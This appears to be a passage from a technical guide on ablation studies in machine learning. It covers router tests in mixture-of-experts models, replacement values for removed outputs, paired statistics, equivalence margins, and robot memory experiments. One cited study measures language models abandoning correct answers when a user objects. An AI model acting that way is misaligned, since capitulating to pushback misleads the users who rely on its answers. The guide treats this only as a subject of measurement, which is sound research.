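| Frozen at its starting values | 9.810 | 10.601 | 22.687 | 24.590 |
| New random weights every step | 11.752 | 11.685 | 26.879 | 26.429 |

The frozen router did slightly better than the learned one in three of the four columns. These are single runs, so the small differences don't mean much, but the router that kept changing was clearly worse.

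A random router is harmless here, although random routers ruined the trained image model, because here the experts had a chance to adapt to it. Suppose a clinic assigns patients to doctors by surname. After a few years each doctor knows their own patients, and shuffling the patients would do harm. The surname rule was arbitrary, though, and another fixed rule would have worked as well. If the clinic had shuffled patients every day from the start, no doctor would have got to know anyone. Roller's routing by position is like assigning patients by appointment time. The rule never changes, but the same patient keeps seeing different doctors.

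An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much the timing matters, although it concerns which layer owns which expert, not the router itself. In their method, every layer can use every expert for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps, and then each expert is permanently assigned to one layer. A random allocation fixed before training gave a final loss of 1.9319, about the same as a standard model's 1.9317, as expected, because untrained experts are interchangeable. Imposing the same random allocation after the first 2,000 steps gave a loss of 1.9173, compared with 1.9040 for an allocation based on which experts each layer had come to use. The random allocation therefore lost about half of the method's gain, even with 58,000 steps left to adapt.

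Which expert does which job seems to matter less if training happens after the jobs are assigned. *Monkey Jump* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method with routed modules, reports that accuracy on a sentiment task stayed between 91.6% and 93.0% across ten random shuffles of which module each expert slot controls.

A model can still learn routing when its router is frozen, so the frozen-router results don't show that routing needn't be learned. A frozen router computes its scores from the token's internal representation, which can still change during training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent tokens so that the frozen router sends them somewhere useful. If so, the model has learned its routing in weights outside the router.

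#### Recent results

*Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) went further and removed the router's parameters altogether. With eight experts, for example, the layer reads eight fixed entries of the token's internal vector as the experts' scores. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 27.4, compared with 26.7 for a learned router and 27.0 for a frozen random one. A router that drew fresh random scores every time got 34.6, slightly worse than the 33.6 of a smaller model without experts. Over three repeats of the training, the learned and parameter-free routers had nearly identical average validation losses, at 2.711 and 2.712. Plots of the trained models suggest that the network had learned to put routing information into the chosen entries.

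However, the main experiments left out the load-balancing loss, which learned routers often rely on. In a separate comparison on another model, the parameter-free router had the lower loss without balancing (2.838 versus 2.842), but the learned router had the lower loss with it (2.821 versus 2.833). Each figure comes from one run, but the second gap is more than three times the standard deviation of about 0.003 that Mohamud and colleagues found between repeated runs in a similar setup. Evaluators should give each version the training recipe that suits it, because otherwise they may measure the effect of the recipe instead of the router.

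*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) also reports lower perplexity with learned routing, in models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. A learned router reached a perplexity of 33.9 to 34.4 over three runs, compared with 35.0 in a single run with frozen random routing and 36.0 in a single run with a fixed rule based on position.

Fixed uniform weights are a harsher replacement than a frozen router because they give every input the same mix of experts. In experiments by Veselý and Jitaru, uniform weights did worse than learned routing on all four tasks, and adding a router improved results by about 20% on one of the image tasks. This suggests that varying the mix by input helps. The experiments didn't include a frozen router, so they don't show that the router's weights need training. Adding the router also made the model bigger, which may explain some of the improvement.

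### Training without the component at equal cost

A fair test of whether a component is worth having compares the model with one that uses the same resources elsewhere. For a mixture of experts, the obvious alternative is a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters. A dense model can match the mixture's computation per token or its total parameter count, but usually not both.

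In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model with a learned router had 295 million parameters, of which 182 million were active for any one token. Its perplexity on OpenWebText was 22.63. A dense model with 182 million parameters had a perplexity of 24.39, so the experts and router clearly helped at equal computation. A dense model with 295 million parameters reached 22.70, so they made almost no difference at equal size. A model whose router got new random weights at every step reached only 26.88, worse than the smaller dense model, so the developers would have done better to leave that router out.

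In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, mixture-of-experts models scored around 34 (lower is better), close to the 34.5 of a dense model with equal computation. A dense model of equal total size did much better, scoring 29.4, but it used about 93 times as much computation in the layers that the experts replace. Someone short of memory would choose the equal-size dense model, though the extra computation might rule it out for someone short of computing time.

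Results from larger models look more favorable to the experts, at least at equal computation. Huang and colleagues compared standard mixture-of-experts models with dense models that had the same number of active parameters, at four sizes from 182 million to 830 million. The experts lowered the loss by 0.07 to 0.11 at every size.

The shape of the dense model also matters, because a weak baseline can make almost any component look worthwhile. Roller and colleagues built two dense models with 755 million parameters each, one with wider layers and one with more layers. A hash-routed model with 751 million parameters scored 23.16 (lower is better), which was better than the wide model (23.32) but worse than the deep one (22.72).

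These comparisons test the router and experts together. A router has no function in a model without experts, so an evaluator can't remove it alone and still have a sensible system.

### Separating content from extra computation

A new component nearly always adds parameters or computation, which can improve a system even if nothing uses the information the component was meant to supply. This is the *capacity confound*. For example, Lazaridou and Baroni warn about the extra capacity that a message channel adds.

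The confound can appear even when two versions differ only in their routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak first compared their learned router, which chooses experts by the angle between vectors, with a standard linear one. The standard router reached a perplexity of 32.76, better than their router's 33.93 (lower is better), but it had 8.4 million parameters to their router's 1.6 million. When they enlarged their router to the same size, it reached 33.14, so 67% of the gap was due to the router's size rather than how it chose experts. They also doubled the width of the experts, which made the whole model about 20% larger, but perplexity worsened to 34.92. So matching total size isn't enough when extra parameters could be more useful in one part of the model than in another.

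Similar problems arise when a component adds tokens, such as retrieved memories or latent reasoning steps. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can draw on the results. Extra tokens therefore let the model do more computation, regardless of their content. If accuracy falls when an evaluator deletes them, the cause may be the loss of their content or just the loss of that computation.

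An equal-compute control keeps the extra computation but removes the content of the extra tokens. The evaluator trains a second model with the same number of extra tokens in the same positions, and fills them with placeholders that are the same for every input. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right without extra tokens, 68% with latent reasoning steps and 67% with placeholders. Then seven of the eight points come from having the extra tokens, and at most about one comes from the content of the reasoning steps. Researchers have tested latent visual reasoning this way.

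The second model needs to train with the placeholders. If the evaluator inserts them only at test time, accuracy may drop just because they are unfamiliar. The result would measure how much the trained model depends on its usual tokens, which is a different question.

Placeholders match the computation needed to process the tokens but not the computation needed to produce them. A memory system, for instance, also spends time searching. To claim that a component is worth the extra time, the evaluator should give the comparison system the same amount of time, perhaps for more attempts at the task.

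| Claim | Comparison that tests it | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The trained system depends on the component | Replace its output after training, in one place and then in several at once | Whether another version would have served as well if the system had trained with it |
| The content of its output affects the outcome | Swap outputs between cases, or substitute others of the same form and cost, and look at hard cases separately | Whether the component supplies the best content it could |
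| Learning the component helped | Retrain with a frozen, random or hand-written version of the same size, each with a suitable training recipe | Whether other parts of the system learned the component's job |
| The component is worth having | Retrain without it and spend the same memory or computation elsewhere | Whether the benefit comes from its content or from extra capacity |
| The benefit comes from content and not from extra computation | Retrain with placeholders of the same number and size | Whether the content is worth the cost of producing it |

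## Choosing what to put in the component's place

When an evaluator removes a component's output from a trained system, the choice of what replaces it can decide the result. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tested a version of Monet, a model that computes latent reasoning steps before it answers a question about an image. The model normally got 76% of questions right. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers skipped the steps (78%) or replaced them with steps computed from part of an unrelated image (75%), but it fell to 41% when they replaced the steps with zeros. An evaluator who tried only zeros would have concluded that the steps were essential.

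If accuracy holds up with even one replacement that carries no information about the case at hand, the system didn't need the component's real content to reach that accuracy. A drop is harder to interpret because the replacement itself may have done damage, so the result with zeros doesn't refute the result with skipping.

The argument covers only the cases tested, and it doesn't rule out that another part of the system compensated. An evaluator who tries many replacements on a small sample may also find one that looks harmless by chance, and should test it again on new cases.

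### Lost information and disruption

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information that the system needed, and only the performance loss from deletion reflects what the component contributed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, so the system may treat the case as a different one, or the new value may conflict with the other values in the system in a way that never happened in training.

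Suppose a model has two possible inputs with different correct labels, and only one component distinguishes them. Without that component's information, the sensible prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If an evaluator replaces the component's output with its output for the other input, the model assigns 100% probability to the wrong label and its loss is infinite.

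The main false positive occurs when the replacement value is one the system never received in training, which is why Lowe and colleagues warn about setting messages to zero. Suppose a component always outputs 10, plus a small fluctuation that nothing uses, and the next layer has learned to subtract 10. If the output is set to zero, the subtraction gives −10 instead of the usual values near 0, and later computations may go wrong. The component then looks essential, although a constant 10 would work just as well.

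In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured how much damage a change can do regardless of what it removes. MambaVision is an image classifier built from two types of block. Replacing a block's output with its average shifts the model's internal state by Δ, the average minus the real output. For comparison, they kept the real output and added the values of Δ to it in shuffled order. This shift has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

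In a test on 50,000 images, replacing the output of the block that looked most important in the smallest model with the average lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled shift lowered it by 1.29 points, so the block's top rank seems to reflect a fragile position in the network. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the real replacement lowered accuracy by 0.016 points less than the shuffled one, with a 90% interval from 0.044 less to 0.016 more.

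The method can detect content when it is present. In DeiT-Small, a different image model, the real replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. Replacing a single MambaVision block also does so little damage that there isn't much room for a difference between real and shuffled replacements. When Kousar and Zia replaced all six blocks of one type together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled shifts, so the blocks do carry content jointly.

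### The common replacements

Replacing an output with *zeros* removes both its content and its usual level. Zeros carry no information about the case, so it is informative if the replacement does no harm. But zero is an arbitrary value to a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Models trained with dropout are an exception, because dropout sets random outputs to zero during training and later layers learn to work without them. Li and Janson caution that dropout also encourages many parts of a model to share the same work. Retraining a model with dropout to test it would therefore change the model being tested.

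*The average output* removes the variation between cases and keeps the usual level. This is the right choice in the example of the component that outputs 10. It can mislead if the component never produces a value close to its average, such as when it outputs either +1 or −1 and the average is near 0. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant if later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, but it can be arbitrarily bad in a highly nonlinear network.

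The average also depends on which cases go into it. In one experiment on larger images, Kousar and Zia found that real replacements did 0.23 points more damage than shuffled ones. The difference vanished when they reused averages from the smaller images. An average can even give back the value it is supposed to replace. Li and Janson averaged each word position separately, and only the longest prompts had a word in the last position. If one prompt had been longer than all the others, the average at its last position would have been that prompt's own value, so they pooled the late positions.

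*Noise* removes all information about the case if random numbers replace the output. Adding random numbers to the output instead leaves some information, and the amount depends on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, report that a model could still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than a well-known study used. Too much noise can break the model's internal mechanisms.

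Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by either adding noise to the subject or swapping it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the original values in a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the right answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. On another task, noise made one part of a smaller model look harmful, though earlier work had found that part helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, but call their evidence tentative.

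*Substituting the output from another case* removes the information that differs between the two cases and leaves what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing values from a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with values from one about Joe Biden's. This can locate the parts of the model that process the leader's identity, but not the parts that represent that the answer is a country. Similarly, if half the answers in a yes/no test are "yes", about half of randomly chosen replacements will come from cases with the same answer, so accuracy will fall less than it otherwise would.

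A swap can also exaggerate a component's importance. The swapped-in value is realistic but carries false information about the case, as in the example with infinite loss. A swap also tends to change the output more than substituting the average does. If outputs vary independently with variance σ², the mean squared distance from a real output to the average is σ², but to another case's output it is 2σ², so the swap moves the state about √2 times as far. In MambaVision, swaps did significantly more damage than averages in seven of 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

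Combining parts of two normal states may not produce a normal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal states lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

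It is hard to tell from the replaced value alone which of these has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then checked whether distance from normal states could identify the interventions that gave the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5. Such pathways may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units operating outside their normal range.

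*Skipping the step* removes the content, the presence of any output, and the computation. In networks where a layer adds its output to a running representation, skipping the layer is the same as setting its output to zero. But with latent reasoning steps, setting the output to zero leaves the extra positions in the sequence, while skipping removes them. This may be why the two tests of Monet came out so differently.

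If skipping a component does no harm, that is strong evidence that the system can manage without its content, its presence or its extra computation. Harm from skipping is much weaker evidence that the content matters. Viveiros and colleagues found skipping too disruptive for another model, but a different uninformative replacement preserved that model's accuracy.

The choice of replacement doesn't always change the result. In one test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found the same top-ranked component with swaps, zeros and averages. The choice mattered a lot in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranked components by the effect of removing each one and measured how well the ranking identified known backup components. The score was 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages, where 0.5 is chance.

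### The optimal constant

Li and Janson's own proposal is to search for the constant that does the least damage. Let M(X) be the model's prediction for input X, and M(X, a) its prediction when the component's output is a. *Optimal ablation* replaces the output with

a* = arg min over a of E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

where L measures how far the new prediction is from the original one, and E averages over the inputs of interest. The researchers start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent.

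No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is replaced with the constant a, so a* minimizes g. Zero and the component's average output are both constants, so neither can have an expected loss below g(a*). A random replacement, such as noise or the output from an unrelated case, has an expected loss equal to an average of g over the values it can take, and that average can't be below g(a*) either.

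The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than these other replacements do, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of each of 156 components in turn. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John".

| Replacement | Average loss | Loss from the optimal constant as a share of this loss, median component |
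|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Average output | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Output from the same prompt with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

So for the median component, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from replacing its output with zeros. Replacing it with the output from the same prompt with other names did much better by this measure, but that prompt keeps the sentence structure, so the replacement doesn't remove all the component's information about the input.

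Li and Janson also found that optimal ablation improved three kinds of analysis:

- *Finding circuits.* A circuit is a small set of connections that is enough for a task. With other replacements, search algorithms found circuits that were smaller than one identified by hand on the same task but had 84% to 85% lower loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% lower loss. The hand-made circuit may have looked poor mainly because the other replacements disrupted it.
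- *Locating factual recall.* The researchers removed the subject of a prompt and restored five neighbouring attention layers in GPT-2 XL. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. With noise, no window recovered more than 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise, so the constant separated important from unimportant layers more sharply.
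- *Reading predictions from earlier layers.* They replaced the outputs of later attention layers with constants, to see how early the model had the information for its final prediction. By about layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, this method reproduced the prediction with a loss below 0.01. An existing method, which fits a linear map to each layer, never got that low.

Optimal ablation makes a component look unimportant if it matters only because of its usual level, since the fitted constant can supply anything useful that is the same for every input. The method is therefore a good test of whether the system uses the information that varies with the input, but a poor test of whether it needs the component at all. The loss also measures distance from the model's original predictions, which may be wrong, so an evaluator still has to check the outcome the component is meant to improve. If every possible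 constant misleads the system somewhat, even the best one exaggerates the component's importance.

### Zeros in the wrong place

Even a well-chosen replacement is useless if the code puts it in the wrong place. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in an existing program for testing attention heads, the parts of a language model that let each token draw information from other tokens.

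A layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them. The faulty program zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, when each number could contain contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, the program has to zero that head's slice before the mixing.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again did not overlap.

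The choice of metric also mattered. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. It got 0.0% on a set of addition problems, so its accuracy there couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

Huang then used half of the 200 copying problems to pick the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. On the new problems, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051, and none had as large an effect as the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the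 same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974).

It's less clear that these heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them hurt copying by 0.139 more than addition, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a repeat with 500 problems per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the share rose to 27.4%. The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, where random sets almost never matched the chosen heads. Huang replaced the heads only with zeros, so disruption could also explain part of the main effect.

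### A procedure

1. *Confirm that the replacement reached the reader*, the part of the system that is supposed to use the output. Start by replacing the output with itself, which should change nothing. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a difference of exactly 0.0 in this check. Then inspect the value that the reader receives, including any copies in a cache. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) studied small rounding errors that change a language model's output. Replacing the main internal state at every layer did not repair the output, probably because the errors were in a cache of values from earlier tokens that the replacement didn't touch. An evaluator who overlooked such a cache might take a failed delivery for a component without an effect.

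2. *Use at least one realistic replacement and one that carries no information*, such as another case's output and an optimal constant. If neither hurts, the system didn't need the content in the cases tested. If only the swap hurts, the system reacts to the content but can do as well without it. If only the constant hurts, then either the system needs some output of the usual kind or the constant is disruptive. If both hurt, the content may well matter, but disruption is still possible. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of a set of standards for this kind of research, asks for a comparison of averages, zeros and swaps, and treats a study with only one method as a partial pass.

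3. *Add random components as negative controls.* They should match the chosen components in number, size and layer, and there should be many draws. For one block of the image model Swin-T, Kousar and Zia's estimate of the effect of content fell from 1.65 points with one random shuffle to 0.32 with ten. Random controls can also show that a null result isn't due to a weak intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the directions that encode how deeply brackets are nested had almost no effect on behaviour, while removing a small number of random directions had a much larger one. In tests that restore a behaviour, the content needs a control too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compared the proper donor with one that had the same rule but different words, as well as testing random heads.

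4. *Choose components on different data from those used to test them.* If 144 components all had no effect and their measurements varied only by chance, the five largest would still average about two standard errors above zero. The same applies to an optimal constant, which can fit the quirks of a small sample. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, fits the constant on training data and stops when the loss on separate validation data no longer improves.

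## Measuring the effect and its uncertainty

After choosing a comparison and a replacement, the evaluator runs the system with the original component and with the replacement, then counts what changed. The count comes from a limited number of cases, so it needs a margin of error, especially if the effect looks close to zero.

### Running the same cases twice

In a *paired* test, the evaluator runs each case once with the component's real output and once with the replacement, and compares the two results. Suppose an assistant with a memory attempts 200 tasks, and then attempts the same tasks with the memory's output replaced:

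| | Succeeds without the memory | Fails without the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the memory | 126 | 14 |
| Fails with the memory | 13 | 47 |

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number of successes lost without the memory, and c the number gained. Then

net effect = (b − c)/n = (14 − 13)/200 = 0.5 percentage points

flip rate = (b + c)/n = (14 + 13)/200 = 13.5%

The two success rates, 70.0% and 69.5%, show only the net effect. The flip rate shows that more than one task in eight had a different result. The memory may have helped on some tasks and misled the assistant on others, or the results may vary from run to run.

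To find the uncertainty, score each pair +1 for a lost success, −1 for a gained one and 0 for no change. The net effect is the average score, and its standard error is

√[(flip rate − net effect²)/n] = √[(0.135 − 0.005²)/200] = 2.6 points

A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about −3.8 to 4.8 points.

If the evaluator had used a different set of 200 tasks for each version, the interval would have extended 7.6 points either way instead of 4.3, because one set might have been easier than the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares using different sets to judging two students who sat different years' exams. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy around 50% must typically differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in a paired test.

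Averaging several answers to each question reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Wang separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the noise in the answers, but this was usually the larger part in paired comparisons. An evaluator with few cases can therefore reduce the noise a lot by running each case several times.

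Five paraphrases of one question don't count as five independent cases, because they tend to succeed or fail together. A confidence interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, to estimate how much the result varies.

### The repeat floor

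Some outcomes flip between identical runs. The evaluator can measure this flip rate, called the *repeat floor*, by running the intact system twice. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs of the same models on the same queries.

That paper also explains that two runs give a poor estimate of the floor because a temporary fault during one of them would look like ordinary randomness. The average hid large differences between models, and coding tasks accounted for 73 of the 221 flips. It is better to repeat the run several times and look at each type of task separately.

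The repeats must also use the same numerical settings. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the verdict on about one in ten conversations. An evaluator who ran the intact system at one precision and the ablated system at another could mistake such changes for an effect of the component.

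Random variation between runs widens the interval around the net effect but doesn't bias it, because losses and gains are equally likely between identical runs. It also raises the flip rate, so the 13.5% flip rate in the memory example would be weak evidence of an effect if identical runs differed on 12% of tasks.

The evaluator should also check that the test can detect a real effect by including a *positive control*, a change known to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included two versions of a model that stopped computing at an early layer, which had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in previous work. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as before because the new test used different tasks and a different way of generating text. A positive control can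 therefore show that a test is sensitive, but not how large an effect will be in other settings.

### Testing for a negligible effect

In the memory example, 14 tasks favoured the memory and 13 favoured the replacement. If the memory had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and 14 to 13 is the most even split possible with 27 flips. The difference is not significant, but the memory could still be useful, because the interval includes a benefit of four points, which might be well worth having.

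Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one. Researchers often ignore the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

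An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is smaller than some amount that matters, although no test can show that it is exactly zero. The evaluator chooses this amount, the *equivalence margin*, in advance and then runs two one-sided tests, usually at the 5% level. One can rule out a benefit at least as large as the margin, and the other can rule out an equally large harm. If both succeed, the effect counts as negligible. At that level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

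The memory passes with a margin of 5 points, because the interval from −3.8 to 4.8 lies between −5 and 5. It fails with a margin of 3. Combining this test with the usual test for a difference gives four possible results:

| | 90% interval lies within the margin | 90% interval extends beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly different from zero | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
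| Not significantly different from zero | Any effect is too small to matter | The test is inconclusive |

The evaluator has to justify the margin because the conclusion depends heavily on it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. A gain of 2 points might not be worth paying for in a memory that doubles the cost of each request, but a margin of 2 points might be far too large for a safeguard against rare but serious accidents. Kaplan used a margin of 0.3 rating points because the judge in pilot tests had not detected smaller differences.

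Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This reasonably describes what a study can rule out, but an effect too small for the evaluator to detect with the available cases may still matter. A developer deciding whether to delete a component needs a margin based on how large an effect would make it worth keeping.

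### How many pairs

If the net effect is small, the 90% interval extends about 1.645 × √(f/n) either way, where f is the flip rate. For an interval that extends h either way, the evaluator therefore needs

n = 1.645² × f/h²

With a flip rate of 10% and h = 2 points, the required sample is 2.706 × 0.10/0.02², or about 676 pairs. Halving h requires four times as many pairs.

This isn't enough to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, because the interval would fit only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. Lakens gives a formula for the number needed to pass reliably. For paired data and a true effect of zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

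n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f/margin²

which is about 2,140 pairs for the same flip rate and a margin of 2 points. By the same formula, the memory test needed about 460 pairs for its 5-point margin. With only 200, a memory with no effect at all would have passed about 22% of the time, so the example was lucky.

A lower flip rate reduces the number of pairs needed, which is a good reason to remove unnecessary randomness. But if no outcome flips, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The *rule of three* therefore uses 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the flip rate. After 200 pairs without a flip, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The net effect can't exceed the flip rate, so the same limit applies to it.

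Medical researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. An evaluator who sees no flips should similarly check that the replacement reached the part of the system that was supposed to use it.

### Memory in robots

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, applied these methods to vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. All the experiments took place in simulation. They asked four questions:

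1. Does memory provide a net benefit?
2. Under what conditions does it help?
3. Do changes to the memory change outcomes?
4. Do those effects depend on the particular fact that the task requires?

The third and fourth questions can have different answers. Luo and colleagues separated them using the Remember Color task. The robot sees a coloured cube, the cube disappears, and the robot has to pick the same colour from three or five cubes. Each robot attempted the task twice, keeping its memory for the second attempt. The researchers altered the stored records just before that attempt and compared the outcomes of 388 pairs.

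| Control | What changed | Outcomes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Nothing | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | Each stored value moved to the next number the computer can represent | 11.9% |
| Same-fact swap | Records came from another case with the same target colour | 13.1% |
| Different-fact swap | Records came from a case with a different target colour | 14.2% |

The exact repeat flipped no outcomes and the different-fact swap flipped 14.2%, but changes too small to carry any meaning flipped 11.9%. Without that third test, someone might have concluded that the robot used the remembered colour. The tiny changes altered the robot's first movements in every case, and this was sometimes enough to change the result. The 11.9% may also include side effects of the code that installed the altered records, since the exact repeat didn't use that code.

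The difference between the two swaps is the best measure of whether the robot used the colour. It averaged 1.0 points across the two versions of the task, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4. The whole interval lies within the 7.5-point margin that Luo and colleagues set in advance, so a large effect of the colour is unlikely.

A small effect is still possible. The researchers chose a margin of 7.5 points partly because it was feasible to test, and it is about half of the 14.2% flip rate. In a later simulation, a true difference of 2.5 points still passed the equivalence test 70% of the time. In a positive control, they made the robot's movements depend more and more on the stored colour, and the test detected this only once the gap between the swaps reached 7.2 points.

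There are further reasons for caution:

- The robots performed near chance. In a related run, they succeeded 34.0% of the time with three cubes and 23.5% with five, when a single random guess would score 33.3% and 20.0%. A robot that mostly guesses can't lose much by remembering the wrong colour.
- The second attempt showed the coloured cube again, so the robot didn't need its earlier records.
- The swapped records may not have lasted. In only 70% to 83% of cases did the robot retrieve at least one unmodified swapped record at every decision. This understates delivery somewhat, because modified records kept six of their eight swapped fields.
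- Luo and colleagues developed the four questions and the rules for interpreting them after the experiments had ended. Some individual experiments did have criteria fixed in advance, including the 7.5-point margin.

#### Did memory improve success?

The table shows the main comparisons of robots with and without some form of memory. In it, b is the number of pairs where only the robot with memory succeeded, and c is the number where only the robot without memory succeeded.

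| Task | Pairs | Success with memory | Success without | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell Game, camera on | 200 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Shell Game, camera off | 200 | 73.5% | 69.5% | 9 | 1 |
| Remember Color, outdated records kept or cleared | 690 | 23.9% | 23.6% | 68 | 66 |
| Coke-can tasks | 300 | 91.0% | 92.7% | 8 | 13 |
| Bridge tasks | 72 | 65.3% | 55.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Trained memory plugin | 500 | 10.2% | 18.4% | 39 | 80 |
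| ChainBench | 202 | 74.3% | 39.1% | 71 | 0 |

The estimated benefit in Bridge is 9.7 points, but with only 72 pairs the interval runs from −7.3 to 25.8. In Remember Color, 134 outcomes flipped, but the net gain was only two. Luo and colleagues had earlier compared two memory designs on the same 690 pairs, and the design that kept outdated records did 3.9 points worse. The difference disappeared when they used one design throughout and varied only whether it kept outdated records. But the second test had only about a 42% chance of detecting a harm that large, so they don't conclude that outdated records are harmless.

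In Shell Game, the robot briefly sees which of three cups is the right one and then has to touch it. With the camera off for 85 of 90 frames, reading from memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5%. Ten outcomes flipped, nine of them in favour of memory. If each flip were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen 22 times in 1,024, so p = 0.0215. The upper limit on the gain was 7.7 points, below the 10-point criterion the researchers had set in advance. So memory probably helped, but by less than the criterion. Turning the camera off, the positive control, lowered success by 20.5 points.

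It is harder to tell whether the robot remembered the cup. In another experiment with 400 pairs, scrambling the numbers within each retrieved memory lowered success by 4.75 points, about as much as blocking memory altogether (4.25). The smallest numerical change flipped only 1.0% of outcomes. The drop from scrambling suggests that the memory's contents mattered, although scrambled values could be disruptive in themselves. The researchers didn't replace the memory of one cup with a memory of another. The robot could also succeed even after touching the wrong cup first. In a separate test with the camera on, the first cup it visited was correct in only about half of its successes, with or without memory.

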